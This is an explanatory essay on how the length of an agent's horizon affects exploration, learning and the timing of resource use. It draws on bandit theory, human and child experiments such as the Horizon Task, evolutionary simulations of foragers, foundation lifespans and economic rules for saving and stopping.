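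The logarithm appears because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of trials. If an agent wrongly dismisses the best option early in its life, it gets worse results for roughly T steps, so it has to bring the chance of such a mistake down to about 1/T. After n trials, the chance that a good option would have produced results this poor is about e^(−nD), which equals 1/T when n = ln T / D.

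Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins that pay 1 when they land heads, one with a 60 per cent chance of heads and the other with a 50 per cent chance. D is then about 0.0204, so the agent has to toss the worse coin about 49 × ln T times. That is around 450 tosses in a life of 10,000 steps, or 4.5 per cent of it, and around 900 in a life of 100 million steps, or less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. If the better coin came up heads 90 per cent of the time, the agent would need only about 2 × ln T tosses of the worse one. A very long-lived agent with only a few fixed options therefore need not spend much of its life experimenting, though these numbers are rough because the bound strictly applies only as T becomes very large.

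An agent with a constant discount factor below 1 may not explore even this much. In the last table, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps gives up on an option after six failures in a row, which happens to one good option in 64. The agent then uses the familiar option for the rest of its life. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, explain why it never returns. When rewards are bounded, an agent can choose optimally by assigning one action to each state of knowledge. Using a familiar option teaches the agent nothing, so its state of knowledge stays the same and it makes the same choice at every later step.

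Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) describes a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know which will earn more. If the shop discounts the future and experiments optimally, it will eventually charge one price for ever, and that may be the worse price. Two identical shops with identical customers may settle on different prices because one was unlucky early on. Hutter notes that for any discount factor γ below 1, however close, the optimal policy in a bandit problem can get stuck on a worse option.

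The agent is still acting rationally when this happens. Before it starts, it can work out that its expected loss from missing a good option is less than 0.25 units in every row of the table. As the horizon grows, a mistake loses more but becomes less likely, so the expected loss stays roughly the same. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent more likely to end up with the better option, though never certain to while γ is below 1.

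An agent may settle on the worse option partly because it has to stop using one option to learn about another. But some agents can learn about options they aren't using. An investor can study shares she doesn't own, and a government can study a policy it hasn't adopted. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models an agent that uses one of two projects at a time while dividing a fixed amount of attention between them. News about each project arrives at random, but more often if the agent gives that project more attention. In the classical version, where all attention must go to the project in use, the agent stops learning once it gets good news about either project, and may stay with the worse one. If it can give even a small part of its attention to the project it isn't using, it will eventually settle on the better one, even though it still discounts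 the future.

The agent in this model can't use Gittins's rule to decide what to study, because the value of studying one project depends on the other. If one project looks very likely to succeed, studying the other may be more useful, since only surprising news would make the agent switch. Lizzeri and colleagues find that being able to study one project while using another helps most when the discount rate is neither very high nor very low. That makes sense, because a very impatient agent has little use for information, while a very patient one will give up some immediate reward to explore anyway.

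### Information that goes out of date

In all of these problems, a good option stays good. As in the tool example, a long life adds less to the value of a test if the result goes out of date.

In the risky-option example, suppose that conditions change with probability d at each step, so that earlier findings no longer apply and the agent faces the same choice afresh. A finding is still useful t steps later only if the agent has survived and conditions have stayed the same. The weight on that step is therefore (γ(1−d))ᵗ, and the horizon for using the finding is 1/(1 − γ(1−d)) steps. For an agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps in a world that changes every 20 steps on average, the horizon for using a finding is just under 20 steps. When ψ = 0.1 and F = 0.5, even an agent certain to live for ever should refuse the trial if d is greater than 1/9.

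Some findings last longer than others, so an agent should prefer to learn what will stay true. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows that common methods of exploration do not account for this. In its example, an agent tosses one of two coins at every step and gets a dollar for heads. The first coin has a known 99 per cent chance of heads. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. One toss reveals which kind it is, but at each step there is a 99 per cent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. Even just after seeing heads, the agent has only a 50.5 per cent chance of getting heads from the second coin on the next toss, so it should always toss the first coin, however long it expects to live.

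Thompson sampling, a popular method from 1933, does badly here. At each step, the agent draws a random guess at each option's current payoff from its beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Almost half the time, it guesses that the second coin always lands heads, and so tosses that coin. As a result, it earns at most 75 cents per step on average, compared with 99 cents for the first coin. If there are very many short-lived coins and only 1 per cent of them are good, its earnings fall to 2 cents or less.

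Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, in which the agent imagines a whole sequence of future rewards and estimates the reward each option would give now if that sequence were true. Future tosses of the second coin reveal little about the present toss, because the coin will probably have been replaced by then. The estimate for the second coin therefore stays between about 0.25 and 0.76, and the agent never tosses it. If nothing changes over time, future rewards reveal everything about an option's average reward, and predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling. It did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues simulated.

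Change also gives a long-lived agent more to learn. In the world that changes every 20 steps, the trial is still worth making when the safe option yields 0.5, and the agent should repeat it after every change. It makes about 500 trials in 10,000 steps and about 5,000 in 100,000, so exploration takes up 5 per cent of its time however long it lives. In the unchanging bandits, that share fell towards zero as the agent's life got longer.

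How much an agent has to keep learning depends on how unpredictably the best action changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) measures this with the entropy rate of the best action, which is the average amount of new information per step needed to track which action is best. If payoffs rise and fall but the same action stays best, the entropy rate is zero, and the agent can ignore most of the changes.

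### Having more worth learning

In an unchanging world with a few options, an agent runs out of useful things to learn, and a very long life then gives it little more reason to explore. Arumugam and colleagues ask what happens if there is always something useful left to learn.

In one thought experiment, a student wants to learn the digits of π from an unscrupulous geometry teacher. Each day the student offers a string of digits of any length. The teacher pays the student if the string matches the start of π, and the student pays the teacher if it contains any mistake. Both payments are larger for longer strings.

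In the formal version, a hidden sequence of whole numbers replaces π. Naming the first k numbers correctly earns a reward of αᵏ, where α is greater than 1. A string of length k with a mistake incurs a penalty of αᵏ⁻¹(α+1)/(τ−1), where τ is the average number of guesses needed to find the next number when the agent guesses in order. Rewards have no upper limit, and each number is as easy to find as the one before.

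Suppose α = 2 and τ = 4, and the agent's longest correct string earns 8 units. The agent can repeat that string for another 8 units, or add a guess at the next number. Guessing has a one in four chance of earning 16 units and a three in four chance of losing 8, for an average loss of 2 units, so it is 10 units worse than repeating on that day. But it also has a one in four chance of raising the agent's reward by 8 units on every later day, which is worth 2 units a day on average. The guess therefore makes up the 10 units after five more days. Because all these amounts double with each number found, a guess still takes five more days to break even when the agent has already found a hundred numbers.

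Arumugam and colleagues prove two results for an agent with an endless future. Both hold without discounting and with discounting at the high values of γ they allow. Total rewards can be infinite over an endless future, so they compare policies by their running totals. A policy is optimal if, over long enough periods, no other policy gets ahead of it by any lasting amount.

An agent that stops exploring is never optimal, because an agent that finds one more number before stopping will earn more at every step from then on and eventually overtake it. In the ordinary bandit, by contrast, the best policy eventually stops exploring.

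An agent that always explores is never optimal either, because it never uses what it finds for long enough to recover the units it lost while searching. Each time it finds a number, it collects the larger reward once and then goes back to guessing. With α = 2, the agent loses an average of 24 units searching for a number that yields 16 units when found.

From this, Arumugam and colleagues conclude that an agent has to mix exploring and exploiting at random. Their third theorem is that for any fixed life of T steps, without discounting, some mixture with constant probabilities does at least as well as every other policy. The theorem is too strong as stated, because its proof compares the mixture with only a few families of policies, none of which accounts for how many steps are left. With α = 2 and τ = 4, an agent that knows when its life will end does best by exploring until six steps remain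 and then repeating its longest correct string. Over 20 steps it earns about 115 units on average, compared with about 29 for an agent that explores at random half the time and 20 for one that never explores.

They also conjecture that as the lifetime T grows, the best probability of exploiting approaches (α+1)/(α+τ), which is one half for α = 2 and τ = 4. They sketch a possible proof but don't complete it, and the expected totals suggest a different answer. Over 100 steps, an agent that explores three-quarters of the time expects to earn about 25 times as much as one that explores half the time. For longer lives, the best share of time to spend exploring rises towards four-fifths, above which the agent would lose money on an average step.

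The two main theorems don't depend on this. In an environment of this kind, a longer life can increase the share of time an agent should spend learning. An agent that knows when its life will end explores for all but its last six steps, which is 70 per cent of a life of 20 steps and 99.4 per cent of a life of 1,000. An agent that doesn't know when its life will end can't plan for its last six steps, and Arumugam and colleagues accept that an optimal policy may not exist in that case.

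How far this applies to real agents depends on whether their discoveries keep bringing such large gains. In this example, each discovery doubles the agent's income and is no harder to make than the one before. If each raised income by 1 per cent instead, the agent would need 500 steps rather than five to break even on a guess. The agent also knows in advance how much it will lose from a wrong guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that a single careless trial can have an infinite expected loss in problems where the possible losses are both unknown and unlimited.

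Later work shows that unlimited rewards aren't the essential feature of open-ended learning. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) define the bit-equivalent of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. They call an environment open-ended if the bit-equivalent of some agent's rewards can keep growing in proportion to time.

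A bandit with eight options can't be open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify any one of them, so no level of reward requires more than that. Zhu and Van Roy point out that the agent might gather an infinite amount of information by measuring each option's payoff ever more precisely, but none of this extra information would help it choose. Having infinitely many options doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. If the payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, even one with no upper limit, the agent can have tried at most T options by step T, and identifying the best of those takes at most log₂ T bits.

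Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment, where the agent always has more to learn. The agent has an endless row of switches and can turn on any finite number of them at each step. Its reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. Each value is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so most switches lower the reward, but about one in six raises it. Once the agent has learned a switch's value, it leaves the switch on if the value is positive and off otherwise, which adds about 0.08 units on average to the reward at every later step.

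Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here because it considers all of the switches at once. Among infinitely many unknown switches, its random guesses make infinitely many look good, and most of those are actually bad. An agent that only ever considers the first hundred switches avoids this problem but eventually has nothing left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and adding more at a suitable pace. The student learning π also does better in stages. In a two-digit version of that problem, Arumugam and colleagues found that Thompson sampling could take up to 90 guesses, while a method that learned one digit at a time never took more than 20.

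Zhu and Van Roy also describe a version in which the reward is always 0 or 1, and the sum of the switches affects the probability of getting a 1. This version is open-ended too, so an agent can keep needing more information for ever even though its reward has a ceiling. But each discovery helps less than the last. When the switches add up to 5, the agent already succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time, and everything it has yet to learn could add at most 0.7 percentage points. That is worth less than one unit of reward over 100 steps, but up to about 6,700 over a million steps.

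## How people, animals, institutions and software agents respond to longer horizons

If a longer future makes information more valuable, people should explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Free choices are a poor test of this because people return to options that have turned out well, and so end up knowing most about the options they already like. A woman who always orders the same dish may love it, or may see no use in learning about the others.

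### One choice or six

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, avoided this problem with the Horizon Task, a game in which players choose between two slot machines that each pay 1 to 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. The computer dictates the first four pulls. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start how many.

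The analysis uses only the first free choice, when players have seen the same amount of evidence in both versions of the game and only the number of remaining choices differs.

In some games, the player's four dictated pulls give her one payout from one machine and three from the other. She can estimate a machine's average to within about 8 points from one payout and about 4.6 from three, so she learns more from another pull of the less familiar machine. Favouring that machine is directed exploration. In other games she sees two payouts from each machine and would learn as much from another pull of either. If she then picks the one that has paid less, she can't be doing it to learn more, so the choice counts as random exploration.

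Some people dislike unfamiliar options and some choose carelessly, no matter how many choices they have left. The one-choice games measure these habits, because a player who will never use the machines again has nothing to gain from learning about them. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing each person's behaviour at the two horizons accounts for these differences.

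One formula can represent both kinds of exploration. Leaving out a term for preferring the left or right machine, the chance of choosing the less familiar machine is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is the less familiar machine's average payout so far minus the other's, in points, α is an information bonus in points, and σ is the amount of noise in the choice. With a bonus of 8, the player is equally likely to pick either machine when the less familiar one is 8 points behind. When it is 16 points behind, she still picks it 12 per cent of the time if σ is 4 and 27 per cent of the time if σ is 8. A longer horizon could raise α, σ or both.

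Longer games raised both the information bonus and the noise in the players' choices. Thirty-one Princeton students each played 320 games, and the analysis covered 30 of the students. With six choices ahead, they were indifferent between the machines when the less familiar one was about 8 points behind, which means the information bonus was about 8 points. The bonus was higher in the longer games for 25 of the 30 students, and the noise was higher for 28. The average rise in the bonus was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across students, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

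The students' behavior changed in the direction theory predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Their information bonus was larger than an ideal player's, and an ideal player of this game would have no noise. The noise may still be useful to people who can't work out the ideal choice. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that calculating the ideal choice is intractable in most problems, and that random exploration with the right amount of noise can perform almost as well as possible.

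Directed and random exploration seem to depend on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration in the Horizon Task. Patience is also related only to directed exploration. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, people who discounted delayed rewards less steeply sought information more when they had longer to use it. A patient person should behave this way, but the correlation doesn't show that patience was the cause.

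### Whether people want the information

People might choose unfamiliar options in longer games for reasons other than information. Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, tested this on 163 adults aged 18 to 30. Players had either one or four free choices between two apple trees and tried to get large apples. In half of the blocks, the screen also showed the apple that the other tree would have given. Players then learned the same amount about both trees whichever they chose, so if they explored only for information, the horizon should not have affected their choices.

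But players chose the less familiar tree more often in longer games even when they could see both apples. Seeing both apples didn't significantly reduce the effect of the horizon (p = 0.07). The Horizon Task alone therefore can't show that people work out what information is worth. Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that players may take more risks when they have chances left to recover, or may follow a simple rule such as "explore when there is plenty of time".

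They prefer a third explanation, for which they have some evidence. Players paid less attention to the apples they had not picked, giving them on average about 77 per cent of the weight they gave their own. If a player learns more from her own apples, choosing the less familiar tree still gives her more usable information. As this explanation predicts, the players who learned best from the other tree's apples also reduced their exploration most when they could see those apples. The explanation also suggests that someone who ignores a longer horizon may not be making a mistake, because a person who would forget the result of a test, or fail to act on it, has less reason to run the test.

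### Random choices and impulsivity

Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, gave 580 adults an online game with three trees and either one draw or six. Before choosing, players saw up to three earlier apples from each tree. A tree could be entirely unknown or have produced a poor apple. They registered their predictions in advance and again compared first draws.

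| Tree chosen on the first draw | One draw in total | Six draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with the best apples so far | 52.1% | 42.1% |
| Unknown tree | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Poor tree | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The longer horizon mostly moved players' choices from the best-looking tree to the unknown one. As a result, players got smaller apples on their first draw than in the one-draw games, but larger apples on average over all six draws.

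Few sensible strategies lead a player to choose the poor tree, so Dubois and Hauser use those choices as a sign of value-free random exploration, in which a player ignores everything she has seen and picks any tree with equal probability. In their fitted model, players did this on about 10 per cent of first draws in short games and 13 per cent in long ones.

People who scored higher on a standard impulsivity questionnaire made more value-free random choices at both horizons, but the horizon affected their choices about as much as everyone else's. This suggests that impulsive people choose more carelessly but don't act as if every game were short. The correlation between impulsivity and random choice was only 0.17, and fell to 0.12 after allowing for age and IQ, so differences in impulsivity account for at most about 3 per cent of the differences in random choice. Symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity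 disorder had a similarly weak link to random choice.

Two laboratory studies with the same game found the same effects of the horizon. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) analysed 59 adults, some of whom had taken a drug. The horizon accounted for 51 per cent of the relevant variation in how well people knew the tree they chose, but only 7 per cent of the variation in how often they picked the poor tree. Propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of the brain chemical noradrenaline, reduced choices of the poor tree, and this reduction did not clearly differ between short and long games. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* (Tyrer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2026) found that 122 adults also chose the best-looking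 tree less often, and the unknown and poor trees more often, when they had six draws instead of one. This effect of the horizon is therefore well established in adults, at least in games like these.

### Children and adolescents

Children explore a lot, but researchers disagree about whether young children explore more when they have more time to use what they find. *What's in the Box* (Lapidow and Bonawitz, 2023) reviews two earlier studies in which they did not. Somerville and colleagues found that people begin to adjust to the horizon in adolescence. Zhuang and colleagues compared children aged 5 to 6 and 11 to 12 with adults, and only the youngest group showed no sign of adjusting to the horizon.

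Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik (2025), in *Beyond Rewards*, conclude instead that both children and adults take account of the horizon and of the value of information. Earlier research had found that American children aged 3 to 8 explore uncertain options at high rates, even when this reduces their rewards and even when an adult tells them to seek rewards. Dahmani and colleagues ran a series of studies to find out why. They published the work as a short abstract with no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to weigh against the earlier results.

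Lapidow and Bonawitz's own experiment shows that young children can take account of whether information will be useful. In it, 54 children of about four or five each chose six times between two cardboard boxes of marbles. One box came from a set in which every box held two marbles, and the other from a set with unknown contents. Children chose the unknown box 77 per cent of the time when the experimenter opened each chosen box at once and kept using the same sets. They chose it 54 per cent of the time when she opened the box at once but brought out new sets for every choice, so that nothing they learned would help later, and 42 per cent of the time when she left the unknown boxes closed until the end.

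The unknown boxes paid about the same as the known ones on average, and the groups already differed on the first choice, so the children weren't simply seeking a better payoff. But each group had only 18 children, and every child made six choices. Lapidow and Bonawitz point out that they did not design the experiment to test the horizon. A child may understand that a box she will never see again isn't worth investigating, yet not adjust how much she explores to the number of turns she has left.

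By about nine, children seem to respond to the horizon. Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, gave the apple game to 97 young people from London schools, in groups with average ages of about 9, 13 and 17. When they had six draws instead of one, they chose less familiar trees more often and the best-looking tree less often. This response did not differ significantly between the age groups, though with 26 to 38 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The horizon accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in how familiar the chosen trees were, far less than in the adult drug study. The younger groups also made more random choices that ignored how good each tree looked.

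These results are compatible if younger children can respond to the horizon but don't in every task. Tracking how many turns are left takes memory and attention, and a five-year-old who could manage a task with apples may find one with numbers too hard. Young children also explore so much in short games that they can't explore much more in long ones.

*The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports that older adults do less random exploration than younger adults in the Horizon Task. The study links this difference to the threshold at which people settle on a choice. The game gives players of all ages the same number of choices, so the difference need not come from having fewer years left to live.

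### Lives of 50 and 500 steps

Experimenters can change the length of a game but not of a person's life. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) therefore studies lifespan by simulating populations of 1,000 foragers over tens of thousands of generations. Each forager has a small neural network, a program loosely based on nerve cells, which predicts how nourishing a food item is from a cue such as its colour.

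A forager spends the first part of its life learning and eats nothing during that time. At each learning step it meets one random item, predicts its quality, sees the true quality and adjusts its network to reduce the error. For the rest of its life it chooses one of five items at each step and eats it. Foragers that gather more energy have more offspring, which inherit the parent's network as it was before learning and the parent's number of learning steps, with occasional mutations. The link between cue and quality can shift from one generation to the next, so inherited preferences may be out of date.

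When this link shifted every generation, foragers that lived for 500 steps evolved to spend about 17 of them learning, or 3.4 per cent of their lives. Seventeen steps would be 34 per cent of a 50-step life. Foragers that lived for 50 steps evolved to learn for fewer steps than the longer-lived foragers but for a larger share of their lives, as the theory predicts for a world that stays the same during a life. They couldn't cut learning much further, because fewer than five steps of it did little good, and five steps are a tenth of a 50-step life. After learning, they chose food less well than the longer-lived foragers did.

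Learning sometimes disappeared altogether, more often in the short-lived populations. If the environment changed rarely or only slightly, inherited preferences could keep up with it, and foragers that never learned gained feeding time. Where learning survived, the frequency of change had almost no effect on how long the learning period lasted. The environment in this simulation never changes within a lifetime, so whatever a forager learns stays true until it dies. The result therefore does not conflict with the finding that information is worth less when it goes out of date sooner.

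The simulation covers only two lifespans. Foragers die at a fixed age, they do all their learning at the start, and learning never puts them in danger. These assumptions favour early learning and leave out the chance that an animal dies before it can use what it has learned.

An earlier model, *Exploration or exploitation* (Eliassen and colleagues, 2007), does include a risk of death. Its foragers' life expectancy depends on outside dangers such as predators. As Kozielska and Weissing describe it, foragers with a shorter expected life should invest less in learning, and the best speed of learning also depends on how the environment changes over time. In both models, longer-lived animals should learn more in total, even though the earlier model uses a risk of death and the other a known end of life.

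A third model seems to contradict them. Liedtke and Fromhage's *Need for speed* (2019) describes an animal that learns to handle food more quickly and must invest more to learn faster. Investment in learning should then be highest for short and intermediate lifespans. This is probably because a long-lived animal can learn slowly and still be skilled for most of its life, so it gains little from learning faster. A shorter-lived animal learning at the same pace would spend much of its life unskilled. Lifespan can therefore have opposite effects on how much an animal learns and how much it should invest in learning quickly.

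Kozielska and Weissing knew of only these two earlier models of lifespan and learning, and they call for experiments as well as more theory. Models can show which behaviour would benefit an animal under given assumptions, but not whether longer-lived animals actually behave that way.

### Foundations that plan to close

The longest horizon in the games above is six choices, and nobody has observed a person who expects to live for a thousand years. Institutions are a partial substitute. A private foundation, which makes grants from its own money, can plan to last forever or to spend everything and close.

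In 2003 Francie Ostrower surveyed about 850 private foundations, of which 70 planned to close. Whether a foundation planned to close predicted little about its conduct. If lifespan strongly affected how institutions behave, the survey should have shown some of that effect.

The survey could easily have missed a weaker effect. With 70 foundations in one group and about 780 in the other, a survey is more likely than not to miss a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of foundations that follow a given practice. Founders or trustees also chose how long each foundation would last, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that hid the effect of lifespan.

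The result also fits the distinction between lifespan and planning horizon. A foundation's charter may have no end date, but the people who run it have careers of ordinary length and work with annual budgets and grants that last a few years. If they plan only a few years ahead, they will make similar decisions whether the foundation is to close in thirty years or never. The survey therefore provides little evidence about an agent that would still exist centuries later to use what it learned.

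### What γ changes in a software agent

A designer can set a software agent's horizon directly by choosing the discount factor γ, but a higher γ doesn't always make the agent explore more. The effect depends on whether the agent treats its own knowledge as part of its situation.

Q-learning is a common method in which a program estimates, for each action, the immediate reward plus γ times the best total it can expect afterwards. In a bandit problem, pulling an arm doesn't change the machines. If the program's description of its situation covers only the machines, the expected total afterwards is the same for every arm, so once its estimates have settled, it ranks the arms in the same order at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 0.99. Its exploration comes from a separate instruction, such as picking an arm at random one time in ten, which applies at the same rate whether the program runs for a hundred steps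 or a hundred million.

The result is different if the program's description of its situation includes what it has seen so far, as it does for the agents in the Gittins problems. A higher γ then gives more weight to the rewards that new knowledge will bring. A neural network with a memory can learn to behave similarly if its designers train it to maximize its total reward on many different bandits, because networks that explore early and then settle on a good arm earn more.

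Designers often divide training into episodes, restarting the task after each one, and many add up discounted rewards only to the end of each episode. Information that would help only in later episodes then has no weight, even at γ = 1. To give it weight, designers have to count rewards across episodes.

An experiment that raises the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 1.0 tests patience rather than lifespan, because the program runs for the same number of steps at every setting.

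## Gathering resources, and waiting before using them

An agent can acquire money, land and stored food now and use them later, as it can with information. The more patient the agent is, the more these resources are worth to it, and the less it loses by waiting to use them.

### When to stop waiting

Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for when to collect a growing reward. The agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, and collect when the two rates are equal.

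Suppose a store starts empty and gains 1 unit a year until the agent collects it, which it can do only once. After τ years the store holds τ units, so its annual growth rate is 1/τ. An agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent should collect when 1/τ falls to 0.05, after 20 years. At a rate of 1 per cent, it should wait 100 years. At the start, the store is worth 36.8 units to the more patient agent and 7.4 to the less patient one.

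If the 5 per cent is a yearly risk of ending, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the 20 years. Waiting is still right because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. After 10 years, for example, another year adds 1 unit and carries a 5 per cent risk of losing 10, an expected loss of half a unit. An agent that doesn't discount and knows it will end in exactly 20 years also collects after 20 years, but it is sure to last that long, so the store is worth 20 units to it at the start.

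Only the risks an agent faces while it waits are a reason to shorten the wait. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model of an animal that becomes more fertile the longer it grows, the animal should start breeding when its fertility is rising at a rate equal to juvenile mortality plus population growth, a condition that does not include adult mortality. A longer adult life can even lead to earlier breeding, because it makes the population grow faster.

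The rule works in reverse for losses. If a debt grows by 4 per cent a year, an agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent prefers to keep postponing payment, which Tannira and Bettencourt say looks rational but is ruinous. An agent with a rate of 3 per cent should pay at once. A more patient agent is therefore slower to spend but quicker to deal with problems that are getting worse.

The rule also assumes that the agent has no use for the reward except to consume it. If it can save and borrow freely at 4 per cent interest, then at any discount rate it should empty the store after 25 years, when the store's growth rate falls to 4 per cent, and bank the proceeds. Its discount rate then affects only how fast it spends the money.

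### How much to spend each year

Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper, the one that condemned discounting, also contains the basis of the standard rule for spending. Let r be the yearly return on savings, and let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the two cases compared earlier, where doubling consumption cuts the worth of an extra unit to a half or a quarter, η is 1 and 2. The best plan makes consumption grow at the rate

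g = (r − ρ)/η

An agent that saves a little more this year earns a return of r on it. But the consumption this pays for counts for less, both because it comes later (ρ) and because the agent will be consuming more by then (ηg). The plan can't be improved when r = ρ + ηg, which is the same equation.

The rule fixes how fast consumption grows, and the agent's wealth fixes where it starts. If consumption starts at c and grows at g for ever, the agent needs wealth of c/(r − g) to pay for it. The share of wealth to spend each year is therefore

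c/W = r − g = r − (r − ρ)/η

With r = 4 per cent and η = 2, an agent with a discount rate of 3 per cent spends 3.5 per cent of its wealth each year, and an agent that doesn't discount spends 2 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, the second agent consumes less than the first for about 37 years and more after that. After a century it has about 4.5 times as much wealth as the first and consumes about 2.6 times as much.

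At η = 1, the share of wealth spent equals ρ, whatever the return. A perfectly patient agent (ρ = 0) with an endless future would therefore never spend anything, which can't be the best plan if it values only consumption. No best plan exists in that case, and the same problem comes up again when waiting always looks better.

An agent that doesn't discount but has a known number of years left always has a best plan. These are the shares it should spend in its first year if savings earn 4 per cent:

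| Years left | Share of wealth spent, η = 2 | Share of wealth spent, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0% | 10% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.01% |

The effect of a very long life on spending depends heavily on η. At η = 2, an agent with a century left already spends almost as if it would live forever. At η = 1, each year it spends its wealth divided by its remaining years, so an agent with a hundred times as long to live spends a hundredth as much. Economists disagree about the value of η for people, and no one has measured it for an agent that would live ten thousand years.

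The table also implies that an agent should spend a growing share of its wealth as its end approaches. *Retirement spending and biological age* (2018) calculates how much retired people should spend when their risk of death depends on both their age in years and how well their bodies have aged. For one set of preferences, a 70-year-old with the body of a 65-year-old should spend 4.3 per cent of her wealth a year, slightly less than an average 70-year-old. At 80, the best share ranges from 5.6 to 16.3 per cent depending on biological age.

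Patience has little effect on an agent that can barely survive. Tannira and Bettencourt add a minimum level of consumption to the Ramsey rule. This multiplies the growth rate of consumption by the fraction of consumption above the minimum. Suppose an agent needs 10 units a year to stay alive and consumes 12. With r = 4 per cent, η = 2 and no discounting, its consumption should grow by only a third of 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. An observer who didn't know about the minimum would conclude that the agent was impatient.

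Schwartz (2012) argues in *The Perpetual Corporation* that American corporations are obliged to invest as an immortal would, with a long horizon and a low discount rate, because they have "perpetual existence" in law unless their founding documents set an end date. One advantage, he claims, is that an immortal investor can hold assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as forests. This follows from the waiting rule, since an owner with no date by which it needs the money can let the asset grow for as long as waiting is worthwhile.

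Schwartz claims the same advantage for volatile assets, but the case for them is weaker. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, volatility reduces the growth rate that matters to a risk-averse agent by ησ²/2 a year, where σ is the yearly volatility. To an agent with η = 2, an asset that grows by 6 per cent a year on average, with a volatility of 20 per cent, is worth as much as one that grows steadily by 2 per cent. This reduction is the same every year, so waiting longer doesn't remove it. A low discount rate makes the remaining 2 per cent more attractive, and never having to sell in a bad year also helps. Schwartz also accepts that a corporation's managers, shareholders and creditors are mortal and may stop it from investing like an immortal.

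### Holding out for a better offer

Some resources can be used only once, or limit what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a woman selling a house receives one offer a week. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest price anyone would pay. She can't go back to an offer she has refused.

Let x be the lowest offer she should accept. At that price she is indifferent between selling and waiting, so x must equal the discounted value of seeing the next offer. The next offer is below x with probability x. She then refuses it and is left with the prospect of waiting again, which is worth x. It is above x with probability 1 − x, and offers above x average (1 + x)/2. The value of seeing the next offer is therefore x² + (1 − x)(1 + x)/2, or (1 + x²)/2, and

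x = γ(1 + x²)/2, which gives x = (1 − √(1−γ²))/γ

| Discount factor | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of offers seen | Average price accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 22.9 | 0.98 |

When her horizon becomes ten times as long, she searches about three times as long, which is a smaller share of the horizon, as with the bandits. But her search grows faster than the number of bandit trials did, because acceptable offers become rarer each time she raises her minimum.

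The same minimum applies to commitments that last, such as a job that pays x at every step from now on. Accepting the job is worth x/(1−γ), and the value of holding out for a better one is multiplied by the same 1/(1−γ), so the factor cancels out. A known end affects the minimum differently for the two kinds of offer. A job-seeker who doesn't discount and has ten steps left should accept 0.60, close to the 0.63 for someone with an effective horizon of ten steps. Her minimum then falls to 0.47 with five steps left and 0.25 with two, because even an excellent job would not last long.

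A house-seller who will receive exactly ten offers should at first hold out for 0.85, much more than the 0.63 for a seller who faces a constant risk that the offers will end. A later sale at the same price is worth just as much to her, and she knows all ten offers will come if she keeps waiting, whereas the other seller might never see another offer.

### Keeping a choice open

The seller knows how likely each price is, but often an agent doesn't yet know how much an option is worth and will find out if it waits. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the prospect of learning more then counts against a step the agent can't undo, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

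Suppose a dam would earn 10 units a year and destroy a valley that now earns 4. A plant in the valley has a one in five chance of yielding a medicine, which would raise the valley's earnings to 14. Testing samples of the plant takes ten years. On average the valley would earn 6 units a year after the tests, so an agent that compares only averages builds the dam at once.

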